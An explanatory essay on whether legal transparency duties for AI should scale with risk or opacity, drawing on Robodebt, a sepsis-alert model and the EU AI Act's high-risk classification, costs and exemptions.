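# Should Required Transparency About an AI System Scale with Its Risk or with Its Opacity?

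## What a transparency duty asks for, and the two ways to scale it

A transparency duty is a legal requirement to document, disclose or explain an AI system to a regulator, a user, an affected person or the public. General AI laws contain such duties, as do the rules for medical devices and for the models that banks rely on. Lawmakers usually sort systems into tiers, legal categories that set how heavy the duty is, because documentation takes work. Engineers have to write it and keep it current, and officials have to read it for it to protect anyone. Whoever drafts the rule therefore has to decide which systems should carry the heavier duties.

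One common approach is to require more transparency for systems with higher risk, meaning how likely and how severe the harm from a system's use is. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, mostly works this way, with tiers that depend on how a system is used. Another approach is to require more transparency for systems with greater opacity, meaning how hard it is for a given person to understand why a system produces its outputs. The two approaches often lead to similar requirements. For some systems they don't, and the purpose of the required documents then matters in choosing between them.

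### Who reads the documents

Technical documentation is for regulators. It records the system's design, data, test results and known weaknesses in enough detail for a specialist to check them. The provider (the AI Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market) writes it, and most of it stays confidential.

Instructions for use go to the deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses the system professionally. A hospital that buys an alert needs to know which patients the alert covers, how often it is wrong and what staff should do when it goes off, but the hospital does not need the training code.

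People subject to a decision need an explanation of the system's conclusion about them, the facts it was based on, and how they can object. Everyone else gets a public register entry, typically a few lines in an open database stating which agency uses the system and for what purpose. Even an entry this short is useful, because journalists and researchers cannot ask questions about a system they don't know exists.

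A document that serves one of these readers well can be useless to another. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) points out that computer scientists tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, while the law treats it as a quality of the dealings between a system and the people around it. In law, transparency is also a means to something else, most often accountability. When an output is wrong, someone has to be able to work out who is to blame. A sensible test of any transparency duty is therefore what its reader can do with the information. An affected person should be able to contest the decision. The paper repeats a warning from the legal scholars Edwards and Veale that a right to "some" explanation may fail this test. If the explanation doesn't help people challenge a decision, the right may do little more than make low-quality automated decisions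 permissible.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian inquiry into a programme that issued hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts, recommended different disclosures for different readers. Departments should state on their websites that they use automated decision-making and explain in plain language how it works. Separately, they should make the business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. Affected people should have a clear path to a review, and the government should consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit the systems. Three years later, the government had only committed, in July 2026, to developing a framework. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, finds too little detail in that commitment for real optimism.

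### Four systems to try a rule on

Robodebt is also the best example of a system that is both easy to understand and dangerous. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the steps. The welfare agency took a person's annual employment income from tax records and averaged it over the year's fortnights. It then compared that average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the agency inferred that the person had hidden income and asked them to prove otherwise. If they could not, or did not reply, it demanded money back.

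Suppose a casual worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, drawing benefits only in the months without work. Annual income is A$26,000, so the formula assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. The worker truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the formula counts A$1,000 as undeclared in each of those fortnights, which produces a debt. Anyone who sees the formula can find this fault with simple arithmetic. The automation was only a set of business rules, and the Royal Commission called it "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

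Robodebt still did enormous damage. Carney counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people and puts the total cost, including a 2025 settlement, at A$2.4 billion. Speed contributed greatly to the damage. Human staff had raised about 20,000 debts a year, while Robodebt raised 20,000 a week.

The second system is a neural-network alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built one, called Sepsis Watch, in the late 2010s. Hospitals have newer tools, but it will serve as the example here. According to Sendak and other developers at Duke, about nine patients a day developed sepsis in the emergency department, and nearly 10% of such patients died in hospital. Their model combines a recurrent neural network, a type suited to data that arrive over time, with a statistical method called a Gaussian process. It uses 86 variables from the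 patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results and medication, and nobody can follow by eye how they combine into an alarm.

The other two systems are hypothetical. One is a neural network that recommends films. Its workings are as hard to follow as the sepsis model's, but its worst ordinary mistake wastes someone's evening. The other is a spreadsheet that rotates staff through weekend shifts in alphabetical order. Anyone on the staff can read the cells, and a manager can fix an error the same day.

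Simple systems such as formulas and spreadsheets belong in the comparison even though they may not count as AI, because limiting a rule to sophisticated techniques is also a decision to leave simple ones out. Carney classes Robodebt as automated decision-making, a wider category that covers any computation that effectively replaces a government decision, and reserves "AI" for systems that generate outputs without explicit programming.

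The examples also separate stakes from influence, which the word "risk" combines. Stakes are only the severity of the possible harm. Influence is how far a system's output determines the decision it feeds into, and it partly determines how likely the harm is. The sepsis alert has high stakes and moderate influence. According to Duke Health, it notifies a rapid-response team, whose members confer with the physician at the bedside and then dismiss the alert, put the patient on a watch list or start treatment.

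Robodebt's influence was harder to judge from its design, in which the formula's figures were only a starting point that every recipient had a chance to correct. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a reprint of the inquiry's own overview, reports that only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact. By late January 2017 the agency had based debts on averaging for 76% of those in the online scheme, 99,404 people, so for most people in the scheme the formula's output was in effect the decision.

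### Three kinds of opacity

Opacity depends on who is looking. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A reasonably skilled user can see how such a model gets from input to output, but the weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson.

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, then at Berkeley's School of Information, distinguished three kinds of opacity, and most later writing on the subject uses her distinction in some form. The first is secrecy, where the owner withholds information. The second comes from the reader's lack of expertise. The third, intrinsic opacity, persists even after full disclosure to an expert because the model is too complex to follow. The distinction is useful to rule-makers because a document has a different effect in each case.

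Opacity that comes from secrecy is easy to remove, at least in principle, by disclosure. Robodebt's formula was opaque to the people who supposedly owed debts only because, as the overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* records, the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Recipients therefore could not tell whether a debt was wrong or unlawful, as UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* also notes, and could challenge it only with great difficulty. The secrecy extended to Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cites the inquiry's finding that the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 left out the averaging.

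Another example is Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which sorts unemployed people into streams of support ranging from self-service to heavily funded help. It is a decades-old logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for estimating a probability, and a statistics student could probably explain it. But the basis of the algorithm is secret, Carney notes, and there are no data on how often it misclassifies people. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the instrument.

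A plain-language account can help a benefit recipient who lacks the expertise to understand published source code. So can an expert who reads the code on the recipient's behalf, which is presumably why the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked for both.

No document can remove intrinsic opacity. Even if a provider publishes every weight in the sepsis model, a specialist still can't tell from them why it flagged a particular patient. Providers often offer a post-hoc explanation instead, which is an account of the output that a separate method generates afterward. These explanations have uses, but Gyevnar and colleagues warn that they may misrepresent what caused the model's output, and that different methods applied to the same data can give very different explanations.

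A document can record how such a system behaves. The developers' abstract, *Deployment of Sepsis Watch a deep learning sepsis detection and treatment platform*, reports that four hours before the onset of sepsis, at a setting that caught 80% of cases, the model produced 1.4 false alarms for each true one, compared with 3.2 for a standard early-warning score. So about 42% of the model's alarms were right, against about 24% of the score's. These figures give a doctor a fair idea of how seriously to take an alarm, but they don't show why it went off for a particular patient. The figures also explain why a hospital might accept an opaque model.

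### Where the two scales disagree

The four systems fall on each scale as follows, assuming their owners have disclosed everything, so only intrinsic opacity remains.

| System | Stakes | Intrinsic opacity | Duty if it follows risk | Duty if it follows opacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare-debt formula | High | Low | Heavy | Light |
| Film recommender | Low | High | Light | Heavy |
| Sepsis alert | High | High | Heavy | Heavy |
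| Staff-rota spreadsheet | Low | Low | Light | Light |

Nobody designing a rule will lose sleep over the bottom two rows. The argument is about the top two.

The assumption about disclosure matters for the welfare formula, which was about as opaque as a system can be to the people who received its letters. A rule could also count secrecy as opacity, but this would have an odd result. Once the owner complied with the heavier tier by disclosing the formula, the opacity would disappear and the system would drop into a lighter tier.

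The argument for scaling transparency with risk is that regulators should focus on where the harm is. A regulator with a fixed number of staff will prevent more harm by reading disclosures about welfare-debt systems than about film recommenders, however opaque the recommenders are. The claims of the people affected also support scaling with risk. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an argument by Jongepier and Keymolen that people often have a legal or moral right to an explanation when someone makes a choice that significantly affects them and that they do not understand. If that right exists when an official decides, it should be just as strong when a machine decides, whether the machine uses a neural network or simple arithmetic. Carney goes further for welfare systems and wants unqualified transparency, including for software that government buys from private firms. If no vendor will sell on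 those terms, Carney wants government to build its own, even at a higher price.

Scaling transparency with risk requires somebody to estimate the risk beforehand, and that person often wants a low estimate. Robodebt's Cabinet paper omitted the averaging and, according to the overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, falsely stated that the new approach would not change how the agency assessed income. Readers of the Cabinet paper had little chance of recognizing the risk.

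One argument for scaling the duty with opacity is that documentation adds most when nobody can check the system by looking at it. A critic could have learned nearly everything about the welfare formula from one honest sentence ("we divide your yearly income evenly across the fortnights"), and a hundred pages of test reports would have added little. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that the algorithm was so simple that its harms were entirely predictable from the outset. No such sentence exists for the sepsis model. Unless the developers measure and record its false alarms, doctors can learn about them only by encountering them in practice. Opacity also makes risk estimates less reliable, because people cannot forecast harm from faults they cannot see. Finally, a heavier duty on opaque models gives providers a reason to choose a simpler model where it works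 as well, although the false-alarm figures from Duke show that it may not.

That argument assumes that people check simple systems in practice, and Robodebt's history only partly supports that assumption. The full online rollout came in September 2016, and outsiders found the fault in about three months. By December the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister identifying averaging as a source of the errors. In April 2017, however, the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. Averaging continued for almost three years after critics had understood the formula, ending shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it were unlawful.

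## Tying documentation to stakes: the EU AI Act

Following one product through the EU AI Act's use-based tiers shows how they work. Suppose a German firm with 50 employees sells software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. The firm trained a neural network on several years of applications and on records of which applicants employers had hired. A recruiter reviews the applications in order, starting with the highest score. A supermarket chain and a public hospital have bought the software.

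### How the hiring tool reaches the high-risk tier

The Act covers only AI systems, so the firm starts with the definition in Article 3(1). An AI system is machine-based, works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations. Most of these conditions exclude very little software, but the inference condition excludes more. In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission treats supervised learning as inference. In supervised learning, a system learns from labelled examples, as a spam filter does from emails that people have marked as spam. The hiring tool learned from past applications labelled by outcome, so it is an AI system.

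An AI system can enter the high-risk tier by two routes. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Those laws cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and the sepsis alert would probably enter the tier this way. Since a 2026 amendment, software that only assists users or makes a product more efficient or convenient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The hiring tool is not part of any such product, so Article 6(1) does not apply to it.

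Article 6(2) of the EU AI Act classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk. The list spans eight areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and the courts. Its employment section covers systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A hiring tool with either purpose is therefore high-risk unless it is exempt under Article 6(3), which covers some systems with little influence on the decision.

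### What the firm and its customers owe

| Duty | Who owes it | Main reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | Regulators |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Deployers |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Provider builds them in; provider and deployer keep them | Regulators, and anyone investigating an error |
| Entry in an EU database (Article 49) | Provider, and deployers that are public authorities | The public |
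| Notice that the system is in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Workers and applicants |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers | Regulators |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | The affected person |

The technical documentation takes the most work. Annex IV requires it to cover the tool's intended purpose, its design and general logic, the origin of the training data, the test results (including accuracy for particular groups of people) and the steps the firm took to manage risks. The firm must keep the file for ten years. Providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, so a tool may go on sale before any official has read its file.

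The instructions for use should tell the hospital's recruiters how accurate the scores are, for which applicants they are less accurate, and how to interpret a score of 62. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output, but it is unsettled whether this could ever force a provider to use a simpler model. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, argues that information about the system's characteristics, capabilities and limits is generally enough. On this reading, regulators would ask for an interpretable model or post-hoc explanations only where an analysis of the particular field supports it, because simpler models are typically less accurate. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, and the reading suits them, but it also fits the article's general wording. If the reading is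 right, providers would need nearly the same documentation for an opaque model as for a transparent one with the same use.

Before first using the tool, the hospital must assess its effect on fundamental rights, describing who it will affect, what could go wrong and who will oversee it. The supermarket chain does not have to do this, even if it screens many more people, because for hiring tools Article 27 covers only public bodies and private firms that provide public services. Both must tell applicants that they are using the tool. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the decision's main elements and the tool's role in it, if the rejection significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

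Few duties apply outside the high-risk tier. If the firm also sells a chatbot that answers applicants' questions about parking, Article 50 requires it to make clear to them that they are talking to a machine. The same article requires marks on synthetic media and labels on deepfakes. None of these duties apply to the film recommender. Providers and deployers in every tier must support their staff's understanding of AI, but this training produces no document for outsiders. Bird & Bird's *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems* counts 30 articles on high-risk systems and one on systems with transparency duties. According to the Commission's guidelines, the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. A provider therefore has a lot to gain if its system falls just below the high-risk threshold.

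### The same tool without the neural network

Suppose the firm replaces the neural network with a points table written by a recruitment consultant. A relevant degree adds 10 points, each year of experience adds 3, and a gap in employment of more than six months subtracts 15. Recruiters use the scores as before. The rule about gaps always moves parents who took leave and people who were ill down the list.

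This version is probably not an AI system. The Act's recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission's guidelines class fixed, human-written rules as basic data processing, along with ordinary spreadsheets. However, the guidelines count expert systems as AI. These are programs that reason from knowledge specialists have encoded, and a lawyer could argue that the points table is a very small one. If that argument fails, the firm does not have to produce any of the documents required for high-risk systems, although the applicants have just as much to lose.

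Robodebt would probably escape the Act in the same way. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, and Robodebt fits that description. But its formula divided annual income by 26, and the guidelines list a program that calculates an average from a survey as an example of software that is not AI. A European Robodebt would therefore fall outside the Article 3 definition of an AI system, and its risk would not be considered. It would still have to comply with EU data protection law. Gyevnar and colleagues describe the two laws as near opposites in scope, since data protection law aims to cover any technology that handles personal data, while the AI Act covers only certain technology, whatever data it uses.

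The AI Act sorts systems by use, but it begins with something close to a test of opacity, because a person can read most of the software it leaves out. The test is crude, since the Act covers expert systems, whose chain of reasoning people can follow, but excludes machine-learning models that speed up weather simulations or allocate satellite bandwidth, no matter how hard they are to follow.

Older statistical models are hard to classify. The guidelines exclude "linear or logistic regression methods" in a passage about optimisation, and treat long-established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a decades-old logistic regression, might qualify for that exclusion. So might many credit scores, even though Annex III lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working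 Document* (2025) mentions plans for an expert workshop to help decide whether credit-scoring systems are AI. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

People disagreed about how to define AI from the beginning. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 408 position papers from the Commission's 2020 consultation. At least 37 called the working definition too broad, often for fear of over-regulation, and at least 27 called it too narrow. The Commission's draft of April 2021 defined AI broadly, listing statistical methods alongside machine learning and logic-based techniques. In late 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, removed the statistical methods to keep ordinary software out. In June 2023 the Parliament dropped the list of techniques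 and proposed a definition close to the OECD's. The final text follows the OECD's approach, and recital 12 excludes simpler software.

Narrowing the definition spared many software makers from having to read the Act, but few of them would have faced its heavier duties anyway, because harmless software would have passed the risk test. The change mainly benefits providers of simple software for uses on the list, like the points table. Documenting such software would take little work, since the table is most of its own documentation.

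### What the tier costs, and how many systems are in it

The study by Renda and colleagues is still the main source on compliance costs. The Commission ordered it from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. The researchers listed the activities each requirement would involve, estimated the hours with standard tables from Germany's statistical office, and tested the results in workshops with industry. They estimated that compliance would cost €29,277 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop.

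| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
| --- | --- |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |

The two transparency items come to about €8,000, a little over a quarter of the total. The study estimated that learning over time, and the fact that companies would do some of this work without a law, would lower the estimates for 2025 by around 36%. But it left out the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, and it counted separately the quality management system, the set of internal procedures that a provider of high-risk systems must have. Building one from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* quotes the study's first-year total for one product at a company of 50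 people, like the hiring firm, as €216,000 to €319,000. A small firm without such procedures would therefore worry much less about the documents than about setting up the procedures.

The Commission's own impact assessment used lower figures of at most about €10,000 for a high-risk system and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification where a system needs it. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, point out that the assessment left out some of the study's cost categories, including the quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff defended this omission by saying that most companies making AI systems already had one. That may be true of medical device makers, but it seems a generous assumption about a startup that sells hiring software.

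In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a much larger estimate, that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. The CEPS researchers replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that this estimate seemed to apply their 17% overhead (€29,277 on €170,000) to all spending on AI, when only high-risk systems would bear it. They were right, so the total cost depends mostly on the share of AI systems that are high-risk.

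Newer cost figures are scarce. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed 44 signatories of its AI Pact, companies that had pledged to meet some of the requirements early. A fifth of respondents expected their compliance costs to be at least 80% higher if technical standards were not ready in time. The Commission's staff concede that no reliable calculations exist yet, because most of the Act did not apply when they wrote. Registration, which produces the one entry the public can read, is by far the cheapest item. The staff estimate that it takes 2.5 hours of work, or about €100.

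The Commission estimated in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and Renda and colleagues assumed 10%. In *AI Act* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI took 106 AI systems for ordinary company functions from a public library and classified them under the drafts of the time. It found 18% high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear, with one system that might be prohibited. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk. If all the unclear systems proved high-risk, the high-risk share would reach 58%, although appliedAI gathered from talks with the EU institutions that most would not. The count also does not account for the exemption later added in Article 6(3), as the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges.

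The appliedAI Institute's newer study, from 2026, covers 628 German AI startups. A language model classified their 2,451 products and uses from public descriptions, and lawyers reviewed the results. Of the 559 startups that they could classify, 25.4% were high-risk, and the institute concludes that the Commission's range does not apply to German startups. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the institute put each startup in the tier of its riskiest use, while the Commission estimated a share of applications. The startups have about four uses each, so the high-risk share of uses could be as low as 6% to 7%, which is within the Commission's range, if each high-risk startup had only one high-risk use. It could be as high as about 25% if all their uses were high-risk. German startups also may not resemble European AI in general.

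### Whether a list of uses measures risk

These counts of systems that match the list don't measure whether the list identifies the dangerous ones, and several legal scholars doubt that it does. Martin Ebers argued in 2024 that the Act is not truly risk-based, because its categories are fixed in advance, rest on little empirical evidence and leave no room to weigh a system's risks against its benefits. Claudio Novelli and co-authors object that the tiers depend on broad fields of application, so lawmakers may misjudge the size of a particular risk. They would instead assess concrete scenarios, using a method borrowed from climate research that considers the hazard, who is exposed to it and how vulnerable those people are.

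Cases that support them are easy to find. The list covers a tool that ranks twenty applicants a year for a bakery as well as one that ranks two million for a supermarket chain. It includes pricing life and health insurance but not car insurance.

The main argument for a list is that it is predictable. The hiring firm can look up its product before spending money on development, and an official can check the answer without redoing a risk analysis. The entries are also narrower than critics sometimes assume. CEPS pointed out that in education, the draft list covered only tools that assess students or determine access. The Commission can amend the list without a new law, so lawmakers don't have to get every entry right the first time.

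How predictable the Act's classification is depends on the field. In 2023, appliedAI found hiring tools easy to classify, but more than 70% of the systems for accounting and finance were unclear. When the Commission asked a panel of small and medium-sized firms about difficulties with the Act, the most common answer, at 30%, was uncertainty about its scope and which rules apply. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, which should help. Still, a scenario-based assessment would probably be less predictable in every field. If the provider carried it out, the estimate would come from the party that gains most from a low one, as with Robodebt's Cabinet paper. A list at least limits the provider's discretion to describing what the product is for.

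### Later dates, and less paperwork for smaller firms

As of December 2026, the hiring firm does not yet have to produce the documents required for high-risk systems. The main duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. But the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards, and many governments were late in naming enforcement authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, gives these delays as the reason for postponing the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The duties in Article 50 already apply.

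Under the amending regulation (official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the Act will apply to systems already in service before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the firm starts selling its tool in November 2027 and then makes no significant design changes, the supermarket chain can keep using it without the documents. This exemption gives firms a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns, even though the software may need correcting. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

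The same regulation also extends relief based on a third factor, company size. Small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets, could already submit simplified technical documentation. Small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and higher financial limits, now can too. The Commission must produce a simplified form, and the outside bodies that assess products must accept it. Smaller firms without partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management system, which is worth far more to the hiring firm than shorter documentation.

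The regulation's stated reason for extending the relief to mid-caps is that they have administrative burdens similar to those of small firms, and that a company should not face the full rules abruptly as it grows. Fixed costs are a greater burden for a small provider, but headcount indicates what a company can afford, not how many people its AI system affects. A 50-person software firm can score more applicants than a large manufacturer that built a tool only for its own vacancies. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the extension, while the EU's economic and social committee supported it.

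The expected savings are small. The Commission estimates that simplified documentation will save a mid-cap company about €2,000 per system, a quarter of the €8,000 cost of documents and information. The total would be €2.5 million a year across some 1,250 companies. Whether regulators lose anything will depend on the simplified form, which must still cover every element of Annex IV.

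## Deciding how much influence counts, and how it gets understated

The AI Act lists uses, but software can affect decisions a lot or very little within a single use. Suppose the German firm adds two features to its hiring tool. One converts PDF CVs into a standard form, and the other drafts job advertisements from a recruiter's notes. Like the 0-to-100 score, both are used in recruitment, but neither has much effect on who gets the job. A rule based only on stakes would require the same documents for all three. An influence test would distinguish them by how much each affects the decision.

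Influence is much easier to play down than stakes. No vendor can plausibly deny that a job matters to the person applying for it, but almost every vendor can truthfully claim that a human makes the final decision. This is true at the supermarket chain, where a recruiter signs every rejection. But suppose 400 people apply for a post, and the recruiter reads applications from the highest score down and stops after finding ten people to interview. If that takes 40 applications, the score alone determines the outcome for the other 360 people, because the recruiter never reads their applications.

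Influence is also hard to measure because it depends on how often a different output would have changed the decision, which nobody observes directly. If doctors act on 90% of a system's alarms, the alarms may be prompting them to act, or the doctors may be noticing the same patients anyway. Influence can also vary between customers of the same product, depending on how busy their staff are and what else they look at. A provider that has to estimate influence before the first sale is therefore partly guessing, and some low estimates will be honest mistakes. Others will be understating, which means describing a system's risk, influence or opacity as lower than it is so that a lighter tier applies.

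### The FDA's two-factor test

The most explicit test of influence is in draft guidance from the US medicines regulator, the FDA. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first states the question the model will help to answer and what other evidence it will use. It then rates two factors independently. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes relative to all other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer could do, taking into account how likely that harm is. Model risk combines the two ratings and rises when either does.

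The guidance gives two hypothetical cases. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send them home. The decision would rest on the model's output alone, so the model's influence is high. The consequence of an error is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from help. The model risk is therefore high.

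In the second case, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The wrong volume can lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also uses an independent method to measure the volume in a sample from each batch, so the FDA would rate influence as low and model risk as medium.

The second case gets a lower rating because it has a separate source of evidence. Separate evidence is a better criterion than the presence of a human, because a person who looks only at the model's output adds no evidence. So a physician who examines the patient after a sepsis alert reduces the alert's influence, but a recruiter who sees only a name and a score does not reduce the score's influence.

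In the vial example, though, the camera inspects every vial and the laboratory only a few. If the filling machine drifts, the sample will probably reveal it. But suppose one vial in a thousand is short and the camera misses all of them. A sample of 20 has only about a 2% chance of containing one, so the camera is the only check on nearly all the short vials. Rating the camera's influence as low is fair if the decision is whether the batch is all right, but doubtful if it is whether a particular vial is. An influence test therefore has to specify the decision precisely, or companies will choose the version that gives the lower rating.

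The FDA then asks for more documentation when model risk is higher. For some low-risk models, it may ask for minimal information. For high-risk models, it may ask for additional information beyond its full list, which includes the model's architecture, features, development data and evaluation. It also expects high-risk models to meet stricter performance criteria.

The company proposes its own rating, but the FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss it with the agency before they do the testing that the rating calls for. That is practical in drug development, where companies need the agency's approval anyway, but a firm selling hiring software has no regulator it must talk to before launch. The FDA's guidance, issued on 7 January 2025, is not binding, and the US health department's portal still lists it as a draft.

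### How the AI Act got its exemption

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no influence test. It treated every AI system with a listed use as high-risk, which made classification simple and would have put the PDF converter in the same tier as the score.

In December 2022 the Council proposed to exempt a listed system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and so unlikely to lead to a significant risk. This was an influence test, and the word "purely" made it sound strict. But the Commission was to specify later when an output would count as accessory, and until then providers would have had to decide for themselves.

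Under Parliament's position of June 2023, a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to send the national authority a notice explaining why, and the authority would have three months to object. The provider could start selling the system in the meantime, but would face a fine for doing so if it had misclassified the system.

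This was the only version that would have sent each claim to an official with a deadline to answer it. Its weakness was the workload for authorities. Many governments later failed even to name their enforcement authorities on time, and an authority without staff would have let the three months pass without answering. A provider might then have treated the lack of an answer as approval.

During the negotiations that followed, more than a hundred civil society organisations wrote to the EU institutions in September 2023 asking them to return to the 2021 text. They objected that the law would let the companies it was meant to regulate decide whether it applied to them. Less scrupulous companies could opt out, they argued, while careful competitors bore the cost of compliance. In October, Euractiv reported that Parliament's own legal service had criticised the conditions that negotiators were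 then discussing. The lawyers thought the conditions would create legal uncertainty and fitted badly with the Act's aim of controlling systems that pose a significant risk.

Negotiators kept the exemption anyway and agreed on the Act in December 2023. Article 6(3) takes its general test from both institutions. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that the system is intended for at least one of four purposes: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of a completed human activity, detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, or preparing for an assessment. A system that detects such patterns or departures must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.

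The one exception to this exemption is that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, finances, health or reliability. Many of the listed uses are profiling, so the exception narrows the exemption considerably. The hiring score evaluates applicants from their personal data, so the German firm cannot exempt it, even if its customers' recruiters make their own judgments.

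The final law dropped Parliament's notice procedure. Instead, the provider writes an assessment before launch, keeps it in case an authority asks for it, and enters the system in the EU database. An authority can later investigate the classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### The 2026 draft guidelines

The four conditions are vague enough that their effect depends heavily on who interprets them. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), the European Commission takes the position that Article 6(3) is an exception to rules protecting fundamental rights, so providers must read it narrowly, as its examples illustrate.

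| Condition | Could be exempt | Would not be exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Checking a decision and offering a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
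| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits case | Recommending an outcome in that case |

Scoring and ranking fail the first condition because they involve judging the data. The fourth depends on how close the task comes to the final decision. A task can count as preparatory if it gives an official general background, but not if it makes a specific recommendation about the case. The German firm's new PDF converter therefore has a good claim to the exemption as long as it works separately from the score. So does its new feature for drafting advertisements, since Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's summary, cites the Commission's example of an exempt system that generates job descriptions from a recruiter's inputs.

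Under the draft, a system that only assists a human can still be high-risk. Classification depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states for its product, and a human in the process does not change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight took a system out of the tier. The European Commission does allow the type and degree of human involvement to count as evidence that a task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot earn the exemption just by requiring someone to approve the output.

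A provider could also try splitting its product into modules. One might extract skills from CVs, another compare them with the job description, and a third sort the results, with each described as procedural or preparatory. If the modules' joint outputs materially influence decisions about individuals, the draft treats them as one system, and even modules that would qualify for the exemption alone lose it. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions towards a listed purpose. A component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the examination of a case.

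The firm might also rename its product a "talent dashboard" and add a disclaimer to the terms of service prohibiting its use for selection, while its sales presentation shows a recruiter shortlisting the ten highest scores. The European Commission would consider the instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents together, so the disclaimer would not help if the rest of the material contradicts it. If the material presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the listed uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses.

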